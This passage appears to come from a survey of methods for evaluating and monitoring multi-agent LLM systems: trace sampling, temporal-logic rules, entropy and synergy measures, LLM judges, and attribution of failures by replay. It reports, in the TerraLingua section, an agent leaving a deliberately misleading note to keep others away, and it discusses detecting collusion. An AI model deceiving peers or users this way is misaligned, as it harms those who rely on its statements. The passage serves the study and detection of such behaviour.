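In the run with the machine-learning paper, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 made 554 tool calls, started other agents 79 times and received 57 messages from a human operator. Its harness shortened its context eight times. The delegated agents generated 89% of the system's almost 13 million tokens, so someone who read only the main agent's transcript would miss most of the work. Reading everything would take about 650 hours, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

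Adding agents makes each pressure worse. Together they produce more text in the same time, and they affect one another through messages and files that no single transcript contains. They also add choices about delegation that an evaluator may confuse with the model's abilities. In the example run, about 2.2 million tokens went to engineering work unrelated to the research, much of it sorting out permissions. This could reflect the agent's preference for such work, a harness that supported research badly, or scientific reasoning that the transcript didn't capture. Pilditch and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations from one run, and suggest changing the permissions or tools and comparing further runs.

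Transect, software by Pilditch and colleagues, places recorded events, token use and descriptions of the agents' activities on one timeline, with links back to the transcript. Language models write some of the descriptions. Pilditch and colleagues warn that unreliable descriptions can narrow the envelope further, because they replace unread transcripts with claims that nobody can verify.

### Storage, sampling and privacy

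Full records of agents can become large because a model usually receives the whole conversation with every call. Suppose an agent makes 500 calls, each adding 2,000 tokens to a context that the harness never shortens. Storing each new piece of text once takes 1 million tokens, while storing the complete input of every call takes about 250 million. The harness can avoid most of this duplication by saving each message once and listing the identifiers of the messages that went into each call.

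Many operators also keep only a sample of traces. The simplest method is to decide at random, at the start of each run, whether to keep its trace. If a team completes 10,000 jobs and one in 1,000 publishes a phone number, there will be about ten leaks. With a 5% sample, the chance of keeping no trace of any leak is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The result is worse if each agent's software decides separately, since all three parts would then be kept in only about one run in 8,000. The flag in the traceparent header passes on the first agent's decision, which prevents this if every other agent follows it.

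Choosing which runs to record by type instead of at random doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows at the start how a run will end. To help with this choice, OpenTelemetry lists the details that software should supply at the start of a span: the type of operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of these shows whether the tester will miss a fault.

Operators can also wait until a run ends, then keep every run with an error and a sample of the rest. This works well for crashes, but about 75% of the failures Ma and colleagues observed in *MAESTRO* raised no error. If the same share applied elsewhere, keeping every run with an error and 5% of the rest would preserve only about 29% of failures. Runs with errors would also be overrepresented in the stored traces, so anyone calculating a failure rate from them would have to count each run without an error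 twenty times.

Moshkovich and Zeltyn suggest recording in more detail once something unusual happens. For the booking-page team, that may be too late, because the coder's note came before the first visible sign of trouble. Agents can also influence later runs through memory. Even if the operator keeps the run that failed, a random sample has only a 5% chance of including the earlier run in which an agent saved the misleading note.

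In a test of 120 runs, keeping everything is usually best, since the runs cost far more than the storage. In deployment, an operator could keep full traces long enough for complaints to arrive, then keep only the spans and file fingerprints. If a member discovers a double booking after the full traces are gone, the evaluator can still see which agents handled the page, but not what they wrote.

Privacy is a reason to delete contents sooner. OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to include personal data, which is partly why recording them is optional. A test for leaked phone numbers would copy those numbers into a log that developers and outside analysts may be able to read. Deleting every number from the log removes that risk, but makes it impossible to tell whether the page showed a member's number or the club's public one. The harness could preserve this distinction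 by replacing each number with its own invented code, used wherever that number appears. It would need to do this before the record leaves the system, and someone would have to protect the list that connects the codes to the real numbers.

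## Turning traces into measurements

A trace may show that the tester's checks lasted four seconds, but not whether that matters. To evaluate the team, an examiner also needs a stated property, such as "the tester approves only programs it has checked", and a rule for scoring each trace on it. The examiner then needs to compare the score with another, such as the tester's score when working alone. The examiner must also know how often the scoring rule is wrong. Without that error rate, the examiner can't estimate how many of six flagged runs out of 120 are real failures.

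### Rules about the order of events

Suppose the booking-page team must not deploy a page before an approved test. Two runs produce these events:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coder submits version 1 | Coder submits version 1 |
| 2 | Tester rejects version 1 | Tester approves version 1 |
| 3 | Coder submits version 2 | Coder submits version 2 |
| 4 | Tester approves version 2 | Planner deploys version 2 |
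| 5 | Planner deploys version 2 | |

Run A passes, but Run B fails because nobody approved version 2. The rule has to apply to each version separately, because a looser rule that only required some approval before any deployment would pass both runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that an irreversible action on any object requires an earlier approval of that same object.

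Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators like G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses G(search → F cite) to mean "every search is eventually followed by a citation". A program can check a finished trace against the formula and will always reach the same verdict.

Elkoussy and Perez combine several rules into a compliance score, which is 1 minus the weight of the violated rules divided by the weight of all rules. If the deployment rule has weight 5 and two other rules have weights 3 and 2, run B scores 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. If the deployment rule had weight 1, the same unsafe deployment would score 0.83. Because the evaluator chooses the weights, also reporting the result for each rule is safer.

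Rules can also distinguish between runs that end identically. *AgentLTL* gives an example of two runs that reach the same answer to a question about some code, though one agent searched and read the files first and the other looked nothing up. A "grounding" rule catches the difference by requiring every name and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. In a team, however, the rule can miss something one agent invented if it later appears in a tool's output. The rule would have flagged the first mention of the imaginary contact list, but it would have passed later mentions once an agent had created the empty file.

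Basic temporal logic is much better at describing the order of events than at describing quantities. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that this logic can express "an alarm follows within k steps" but not a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window, which requires a language that supports calculation. Errors also arise before the logic is applied, such as when someone has to decide whether the tester's "fine by me" in a chat counts as an approval, so the examiner should still read a sample of the passes and failures.

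To look for emergence, the examiner can apply the same rule to component tests, for example by running the planner with a scripted tester instead of the live one. The examiner can then compare how often the planner breaks the rule in these tests and in the full system.

### Loops, message graphs and entropy

Other measurements describe the structure of a run, such as how many times a loop repeats, without classifying any event as right or wrong. If the tester rejects the coder's work six times, the team may be making progress or stuck. File fingerprints help distinguish the two, because a fingerprint that reappears shows that the coder has returned to an earlier version.

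A message graph links agents that interact and gives each link a weight. *TerraLingua* (2026) builds such graphs for a simulated world in which agents look for food, reproduce and leave written notes. Seeing another agent adds 0.1 to the link between them, a message adds 0.5, a gift of energy 1, an exchange of notes 5 and a parent-child relationship 10. One parent-child relationship therefore counts as much as 20 messages, and different weights could produce different groups of agents.

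A program then divides the graph into communities. On average, 41% of the agents in a community read a note from that community, compared with 6% of agents outside it. The program groups agents partly by whether they exchange notes, so the grouping itself produces some of this gap, which makes the gap weaker evidence of a shared group memory. Grouping the agents by their messages and gifts alone would make the comparison fairer.

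Entropy measures how varied an agent's behaviour is. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, calculates the entropy of an agent's actions as

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each kind of action. Suppose the tester takes 16 actions: 8 checks, 4 file reads and 4 reports. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the tester gets stuck and runs 14 checks, reads one file and writes one report, H falls to 0.67 bits. An agent that always does the same thing has an entropy of 0.

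This figure ignores order, so a sensible sequence and a random one with the same actions have the same entropy. Arigbabu therefore also applies the formula to whole sequences, with p as the share of runs that follow each sequence. If all 18 runs differ, this trajectory entropy is log₂ 18 = 4.17 bits, the maximum for 18 runs. The maximum rises with the number of runs, so comparing agents with different numbers of runs can mislead.

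Arigbabu first calculated these measures for 72 synthetic traces, 18 for each of four agent designs.

| Design | Success | Action entropy (bits) | Trajectory entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 39% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Searches | 72% | 1.78 | 1.53 |
| Searches and runs code | 61% | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Plans, then executes | 78% | 2.80 | 1.80 |

The design that searches and runs code took more varied actions than the one that only searches, but it succeeded less often. The traces were synthetic, so the table shows only that the measures respond to differences someone built into the traces.

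A second test used working agents that write study plans, built in two software frameworks. Both had an action entropy of 2.32 bits, a trajectory entropy of 0 and a tool entropy of 2 bits. These values matched because Arigbabu had translated both into the same five-step trace, and any five different steps give log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so the match is not a finding about the agents. Arigbabu rightly treats entropy as "telemetry" and not as a quality score, so a sudden change is a reason to inspect the trace.

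### Information that only the group carries

Mutual information can show whether agents depend on one another, which the entropy of each agent's actions can't. It is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known.

Suppose two coders build the booking page, one writing the database and the other the display. Each tosses a coin to decide whether to number the courts from 0 or from 1, and the page breaks if they choose differently.

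| Database starts at | Display starts at | Page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Works |
| 0 | 1 | Breaks |
| 1 | 0 | Breaks |
| 1 | 1 | Works |

The page works half the time, so its state has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing either the database coder's choice or the display coder's choice alone leaves the odds even, so each choice alone carries 0 bits of information about the page. Together, the two choices determine whether the page works, so they carry 1 bit. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, and information that is available only from the parts together is called synergy.

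Partial information decomposition extends this to less clear-cut cases. It divides what two agents' outputs reveal about an outcome into redundant information, which either agent provides; unique information, which only one provides; and synergy, which requires both. Each agent's own information is the redundant part plus its unique part. In the example, each agent's own information is 0, so the whole bit must be synergy. In general there are three equations for four unknowns, so researchers must add a definition of redundancy. A common one is the smaller of the two agents' individual amounts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that no definition is best for every purpose and that some of the requirements used to motivate the definitions are incompatible.

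Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. That would make vague claims testable, but synergy shows where the information about an outcome lies, not whether component tests would have predicted it. A behaviour can therefore be synergistic without being emergent relative to those tests, or the reverse. Separate tests of the two coders would show that each starts from 0 half the time. Anyone who knows that mismatched numbering breaks the page can then predict a 50% failure rate, so the failures are not emergent relative to those tests, despite a full bit of synergy. Now suppose the tester lets a faulty page through exactly when the coder's note is confident. The note alone then predicts the outcome, so there is no synergy, even though the original component tests missed the problem.

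Synergy is also hard to estimate. If ten agents each make one of two choices, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and in 120 random runs only about seven pairs of runs would have the same combination. The combination would then seem to predict the outcome almost perfectly, even if the outcome were pure chance. The full decomposition is also intractable for six or more variables, so researchers usually measure pairs or triplets of agents and combine the results.

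### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for synergy in a game where ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a number from 0 to 50. The group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents are playing. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to react differently from one another.

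Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game, another gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Success rates did not differ significantly across the prompts.

One measure calculates how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next, then subtracts how well each agent's guess alone predicts that next error. A positive result indicates synergy, but a negative result is inconclusive because information that several agents share is subtracted several times. Another measure estimates, for pairs of agents, how much information about their next guesses is available only from both current guesses together.

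Agents that never communicate can still appear coordinated because they all react to the same feedback, so the controls matter more than the raw scores. Riedl swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removes any lasting roles, and separately shuffled short blocks of rounds, which disrupts the sequence of guesses over time. A further baseline used simulated agents that received the same feedback but mechanically guessed the midpoint of the remaining range, without coordinating.

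On the first measure, only 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value for all 600 groups was below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen if many groups each show a weak effect, but it means the test can't show which groups are coordinating. On the pair measure, about 32% of groups were individually significant.

Which prompt appears to produce synergy depends on the analysis. For the main results, Riedl sorted the guesses into two classes, high and low. The table instead shows p-values for the pair measure with three classes. A small p-value is evidence of synergy.

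| What the analysis removes | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Behaviour of the simulated agents | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The two baselines give opposite results. Riedl considers the simulated agents the stricter baseline and concludes that only the prompt about other agents produced real coordination. That choice is sound because the baseline removes the effect of shared feedback. But 0.025 is weak evidence when it is the best of three results, and the other baseline would have led to the opposite conclusion. It is also unclear how useful synergy is by itself, since neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success in the game, although groups that had both did better.

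### Language models that read traces

None of these measures can distinguish a sightseeing tour from a conference activity. That requires reading the text, and for long traces researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that assigns labels or scores.

Many judges take their labels from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). With help from six expert annotators, they examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group covers faults in specification or design, such as an agent stepping outside its role. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as the coder ignoring the tester's report. The third covers faults in verification, such as the tester passing a page after checking only that it loads.

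Cemri and colleagues refined the definitions over repeated rounds of labelling, and the annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the study's LLM judge agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply chance agreement of about 74%. If the judge and the experts marked failures as present equally often, each did so only about 15% of the time. A judge that never reported a failure would then have agreed with the experts about 85% of the time, so 94% is less impressive than it sounds, though a kappa of 0.77 is still good.

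Good agreement on one set of labels doesn't guarantee good agreement on another. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of coordination for teams of agents, four experts reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of only 0.40 on whether agents had properly established the facts they relied on. When experts disagree that much, a judge's agreement with any one of them is weak evidence of whether the judge is right.

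Judges also do worse on fine distinctions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had models label whole debates. The models sometimes recognised broad problems, such as a failure to reach consensus, but struggled with labels that required checking whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake. Ma and colleagues gave several judges identical inputs and found that they disagreed about the detailed type of failure. A judge could also count a run as successful because the correct answer appeared somewhere in the trace, even if the team never delivered it.

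Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain collusion, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of clean runs. It will flag about 9 real cases and 50 false ones. An examiner who knows both error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%.

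The correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate. If the true rate is 4%, the judge will flag about 49 runs, and an examiner who assumes 5% will calculate a negative rate for the behaviour. For rare behaviour, it is usually better to use the judge as a filter and have people read every flagged run.

The frequency of a label among failed runs is also weak evidence of what caused the failures. *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST only to failed runs, which is enough to describe the failures but not to explain them. If the coder ignores a report in 30% of failed runs, for example, it may do so in 30% of successful runs too. *Ask Your Advisor* also points out that several of the failures can occur only if agents communicate. A team can therefore fail in ways that a single agent can't, regardless of which performs better.

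### When both judges make the same mistake

El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, used two judge models from different companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label 13,786 messages from 208 group discussions. The agents had no assigned roles and discussed projects such as a food delivery app. El Kandoussi developed the labels on about 35 pilot runs, then applied them unchanged to new runs. A label counted only if both judges assigned it. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.78.

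One label marked messages in which an agent compensated for a teammate that had crashed. A person's labels for 609 of the messages showed that the judges had been counting messages that merely addressed everyone by name, including the crashed agent. Using a second judge had not prevented the error. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement between models shows only that a label is stable, and that checking whether it is correct requires comparing it with the truth, usually an expert's validated judgment.

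El Kandoussi added a filter that removed these false positives. The average kappa between the person and Gemini was then 0.73. But this figure comes from the same 609 messages that revealed the error, so a fresh sample would have been a fairer test of the corrected labels.

In the study, agents working alone showed at least one of five traits in 4% of messages, compared with 64% in groups. El Kandoussi concludes that the behaviour emerges from interaction. Part of the difference is trivial, because a lone agent has nobody to agree with or lead, and four of the five traits fell to zero. The fifth, technical detail, is more informative because a lone agent could supply it, and it fell from 39% of messages to 4%. Putting one real agent into a scripted discussion would be a better component test for the other four traits, because the agent would have somebody to answer.

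### Searching for behaviour that nobody specified

An evaluator who doesn't know what to look for needs to search the traces first. Docent uses language model assistants to help people interactively explore patterns across many transcripts. Inspect Scout runs scanners over stored transcripts, and Transect builds on it. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish structural scanners, which extract recorded facts such as token use, from judged scanners, which use a language model to classify behaviour. An evaluator might find a suspicious exchange in Docent, then write a scanner to check every run for the same behaviour.

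*TerraLingua* automates more of the search. Its world starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each agent lives for at most 100 time steps, but its notes can last longer, and a run of up to 3,000 steps can produce thousands of them. Once the run is over, the "AI Anthropologist", a set of procedures that use Claude models, analyses the logs:

1. It reads an agent's log and tags events and patterns, such as cooperation or aggression.
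2. It checks the tags against the log, corrects them and writes a short summary of the agent's life.
3. It repeats the tagging and summary for each community.
4. It scores the novelty of every new note from 0 to 5, averaging five attempts, and infers which earlier notes influenced it.

The search found behaviour that was not in the agents' instructions. One agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, but wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and keep the path clear. In one community, agents wrote guides that cited earlier notes, a practice the AI Anthropologist compared to academic publishing.

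The search was only partly open-ended. The researchers developed the tags by inspecting early runs and then kept the list unchanged, so the counts leave out any behaviour not on it. New kinds of behaviour could appear only in the written summaries. Averaging five novelty scores reduces random variation but does not correct a bias that all five share.

The "inert" worlds, where agents could write notes but never read them, offer a partial check on the AI Anthropologist's labels. It found less collective memory and division of labour there than in any other condition, and chains of influence between notes were short. This is what should happen if the labels track something real. But it still recorded collective memory about 0.55 times per community on its normalised scale. These labels may be correct, since agents could pass on knowledge in messages, or some may be false positives. People would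 have to read the cases to find out.

*TerraLingua* acknowledges that its observer can misclassify events. The experiment also had no single-agent world, so it can't show which of the notes and plans an agent would have written on its own.

### Checking a pattern that a judge has found

Rules detect only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and a judge told to look for emergent behaviour may well find some in noise. The examiner can use each method to offset the other's weakness by letting the judge suggest patterns and then testing them with a fixed measure on other runs.

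Suppose a judge reads 60 of the booking-page team's 120 runs and suggests that the tester skips checks after a confident note. The examiner defines "confident note" and "skipped check" in writing, then tests the pattern on the other 60 runs, which nobody has opened yet. Testing on held-out runs is necessary because a search through a hundred possible patterns will find about five that pass a 5% significance test by chance.

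Whoever labels the notes should also be blind, seeing only the note and not what the tester did next. A labeller who knows that a faulty page got through is more likely to call the note overconfident. The same applies when the labeller is a language model, so the examiner should also remove model names and any mention of the experimental condition.

If the tester skipped a check after 12 of the 20 confident notes in the held-out runs and after 8 of the other 40 notes, the gap is 40 percentage points. To estimate the gap chance would produce, the examiner shuffles the "confident" labels among the 60 runs and recalculates the gap a thousand times. Only about one shuffle in twenty would give a gap of more than about 25 points in either direction, so the real gap is unlikely to be luck. It could still have other explanations, such as easy jobs leading to both confident notes and fewer checks.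 To rule those out, the examiner has to plant notes at random.

Shuffling can also test the judge. The examiner takes each agent's log from a different run, presents the logs as one team, and asks the judge to describe how the team coordinates. Any coordination it reports is false, because the agents never interacted. This works well for Riedl's guessing game, where the agents exchange no messages. In an ordinary conversation, mismatched replies would reveal that the logs came from different runs.

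The result can also depend on the judge model, the wording of the labels, and whether the judge reads single messages or whole runs. Pilditch and colleagues recommend recording these choices, and their software helps users test whether renaming the categories without changing their definitions changes how the judge labels the data. If it does, the judge is probably reacting to a word like "collusion" more than to its definition.

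These checks work for patterns that recur. If the team does something alarming in one of the first 60 runs, and the behaviour's true rate is one in 200 runs, there is a 74% chance that it won't appear in the other 60. The examiner can still report it as a documented case without estimating a rate, as Shapira and colleagues did with their security breaches, or recreate the circumstances and see whether it happens again.

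## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. It is difficult because an error can become visible long after it occurs. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. Their answer was wrong, and the log showed a code error at step 6. But the cause was at step 2, when a web-searching agent fetched a file with the wrong date. The evidence for this appeared only at step 11.

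### The decisive error

Most research on attribution looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) gives a formal version. Let τ be a failed run, and let R(τ, t) be the run that results if the agent acting at step t takes the ideal action instead and the system continues from there. Then

K(τ) = {t : τ fails and R(τ, t) succeeds}, and t* = min K(τ).

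The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. If correcting any one of steps 4, 9 and 12 would have saved the run, the decisive error is at step 4. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this step from the final symptom, such as a wrong answer, which may come much later.

The log contains τ but not R(τ, t), so any claim about which error was decisive depends on a run that did not happen. Suppose the planner's specification omits the rule against double bookings, and the finished page allows them. A reader can see the omission but can't tell whether the coder would have followed the rule if the specification had included it. Under the definition, R(τ, t) also has a single outcome, but the same agents starting from the same point may succeed once and fail the next time.

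### Who&When and its three procedures

Who&When, released in May 2025, was the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs: 126 from automatically assembled teams, averaging about 9 steps, and 58 from hand-designed teams, averaging about 52. Experts read the logs, discussed the cases they were unsure about, and gave each run one responsible agent, one decisive step and a written explanation. Nobody reran the tasks with those steps corrected, so the labels are expert judgments about what would have happened.

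The benchmark's creators tried three ways of having a language model find the error:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops when it judges that the decisive error has occurred.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

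For a log of 64 steps, these procedures take one call, up to 64 calls and six calls.

Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading it step by step was best for finding the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated all three procedures with six later models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found the same ranking. Reading step by step found the decisive step in 28% of the short logs and 13% of the long ones, compared with 21% and 4% for reading the whole log at once.

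### Later methods on the same logs

AgenTracer used experiments instead of experts to label the step that caused a failure. For each failed run, a language model given the right answer proposed a small correction to the first step, and the system continued from there. If the run still failed, the model corrected the next step instead, and so on. The first step whose correction led to success became the label. For successful runs, the procedure damaged randomly chosen steps one at a time and labelled a step as the cause if damaging it made the run fail.

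This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems. Zhang and colleagues used the runs to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The training rewarded it equally for finding the agent and finding the step, with partial credit for steps close to the labelled one. A guess one step away received 61% of the step reward, and one two steps away received 14%.

Some of the labels may be wrong by chance, because the published procedure continues each corrected run only once. If each continuation had a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, and the real decisive error were at step 10, the procedure would label one of the nine earlier steps instead 61% of the time.

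The table shows how often various methods found the decisive step in Who&When without knowing the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 6% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | 19% |
| AgenTracer | 37% | 21% |
| CORRECT | 52% | 21% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 59% | 31% |

Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B. But in this setting, Claude Sonnet 4 found slightly more of the steps that caused failures across all 184 logs, which contradicts the AgenTracer paper's claim that the trained model consistently beats much larger ones. AgenTracer was much better at finding the responsible agent, with 64% against Claude Sonnet 4's 51%. When failing systems received AgenTracer's diagnoses before trying again, their performance improved by between 4.8% and 14.2%.

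The last two rows come from a different group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. CORRECT is a diagnostic method that draws on a store of past errors. DuoTrace is a filter for such methods. It learns what successful runs look like, scores each step of a failed run by how unusual it is, and keeps the most unusual fifth, along with the steps directly before and after each one in the chain of calls. This leaves less irrelevant text for the judge to read. DuoTrace improved all six methods in the study, although the gain for CORRECT on the long logs was only six more correct answers out of 58.

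DCFA builds a graph of which steps depended on which others, then has a language model estimate how the run would have ended if certain steps had been corrected. DCFA is given the correct answer to the task, so its scores don't belong in the table. AgenTracer also reports results for its model when given the answer, which allows a fairer comparison. Averaged across six models, DCFA found the decisive step in 45% of the short logs and 21% of the long ones. AgenTracer found it in 43% and 21%.

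Even comparisons like this are rough. When DeepSeek-R1 was given whole logs, it found the step that caused the failure in about 30% of the short logs in AgenTracer's tests but 17% in DCFA's. Different prompts or model versions may explain this gap, but it is as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

### Fuller records and contested labels

The logs in Who&When show what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete inputs, tool records and descriptions of each system. With outputs alone, their static method found the decisive step in 17% of runs and the agent in 54%. With the full record, the same method found the step in 30% of the same runs and the agent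 in 66%. Most of the gain came from the inputs, since removing only these reduced step accuracy to 19%. Letting the method rerun the system to check possible causes found the decisive step in only about six more runs.

The 30% can't be compared with scores on Who&When, partly because the two benchmarks define the decisive error differently. If the coder makes a mistake and the tester fails to catch it, Chen and colleagues blame the tester, whose job was to catch it, because the run could still have been saved until then. Who&When's earliest-step rule blames the coder.

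*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is a single right answer. Three experts independently marked the steps that led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked, only 16% were marked by all three experts, and 56% were marked by only one. For example, an expert who expected the agents to search the web first might blame them for starting with code, while another might consider that reasonable. The paper concludes that the low scores in earlier work came mainly from benchmarks that accept only one answer.

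That conclusion seems too strong. Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than choosing only one. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators for the earliest step where a repair could start in each of 536 failed runs, and all three chose the same step 74% of the time. Disagreement between experts limits how high a score can meaningfully go, but it probably doesn't explain scores of 20%.

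*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids expert judgment by replaying a successful run up to some step and then planting a fault. This gives 12,326 failed runs with known labels. But each has only one planted fault, so the benchmark is poorly suited to testing attribution when several errors combine.

### Restoring a checkpoint and changing one step

Counterfactual replay tests whether a suspected step caused the failure. The evaluator restores the system to its state just before that step, corrects the step, and lets the same agents continue. Because results vary between runs, the evaluator repeats this several times.

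Suppose the evaluator suspects that the page allows double bookings because the planner left the rule against them out of the specification. The evaluator restores the files, memories and contexts from just before the handover, then continues the run 20 times with the original specification and 20 times with the missing line added. The page works in 2 of the 20 runs with the original specification (10%) and 14 of the 20 with the added line (70%).

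This suggests that, from this state and with these agents, adding the line raises the chance of success by about 60 percentage points. With only 20 continuations on each side, the 95% interval is about 30 to 77 points.

The result also helps estimate whether the line would have prevented the original failure. If the two rates are accurate, 10 of every 100 continuations would succeed without the line and 70 would succeed with it. Of the 90 that would fail without the line, between 60 and 70 would therefore succeed with it. If the original run was a typical failure from this state, the chance that the line would have prevented the failure is between 67% and 78%.

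The experiment doesn't show that the omission was the only cause, since 30% of the corrected runs still failed. It also doesn't show that the omission was the earliest cause. The planner may have left out the rule because the club's request was vague, and a clearer request might have worked just as well.

The continuations with the original specification are necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any repair. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls them a placebo and uses them to score diagnoses. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures by single agents in a simulated retailer's back office and asked 13 models to name one step and a replacement action for each. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 points more than the placebo, but 5 failures remained that no model could repair. The software removed free-text explanations from the replacement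 actions so that a model couldn't use them to tell the agent the solution. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a correction can work without being at the earliest cause of the failure.

Scoring by replay also makes it harder to do well by guessing. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on some existing benchmarks. In their own test, forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17 points.

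Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, identifies another way chance can mislead. Suppose the coder always makes the same mistake and the tester catches it half the time. Redoing any step before the test gives the tester another chance, so half the reruns succeed even if the evaluator redoes a planning step that had nothing to do with the failure. An evaluator using the earliest-step rule could then blame that planning step. Shah instead chooses the latest step where redoing the decision still makes a clear difference, which here is the test. This tends to identify the last missed chance to prevent the failure, which may not be where the problem began. When the evaluator is testing a specific correction, a placebo also solves the problem, because the tester gets another chance in both sets of continuations.

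### Whether the restored run is the same run

A replay tells us about the original failure only if the restored state matches the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model and tools that failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

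The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the original. They recommend comparing an unchanged replay with the original run before drawing conclusions, and found no such measurement reported for any of the existing replay methods they examined. It is less clear how much the mismatches matter, because the final outcomes were the same in every case. Evaluators usually can't control the randomness of hosted models, so with those they may only be able to check that success rates match.

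The evaluator must also decide which parts of the state to correct. If the planner's faulty specification has already led the coder to write faulty code, correcting the specification but keeping the code creates a situation that would never have arisen. To measure the full effect of the omission, the evaluator has to restart the run from a point before the coder began. Emails and payments can't be undone, so replay usually needs a sandbox.

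Evaluators can use replay to test the effect of a message's apparent sender as well as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that presented models with identical false claims, either as their own reasoning or as coming from another source, such as a user or a tool. Changing the apparent source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. An evaluator could use the same method to test whether a team's tester accepts a claim because of its wording or because it comes from the coder.

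Replay with real multi-agent systems repairs only a minority of failures. Luan and colleagues replayed 536 failed runs from three frameworks. Restarting the whole task up to three times repaired at most 6.9% of them, while a single targeted change to a suspicious step repaired 20%. The targeted change was clearly better than luck, but about four in five failures remained. Some may have remained because the step or the correction was wrong, and others because no single correction was enough.

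### When both omissions matter, or either would do

Suppose a booking page and its confirmation email must both hide members' phone numbers. One coder forgets to hide them on the page, and another forgets in the email. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves the numbers exposed, so K(τ) is empty and the run has no decisive error. *Who Broke the System?* defines the decisive error only when K(τ) contains at least one step.

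In another run, the coder doesn't prevent double bookings and the tester doesn't check for them. Correcting either mistake is enough to make the page work, because if the tester tries a double booking, the test exposes the fault and the coder repairs it.

| | Page and email both expose numbers | Coder omits rule, tester omits check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only the earlier omission | Fails | Works |
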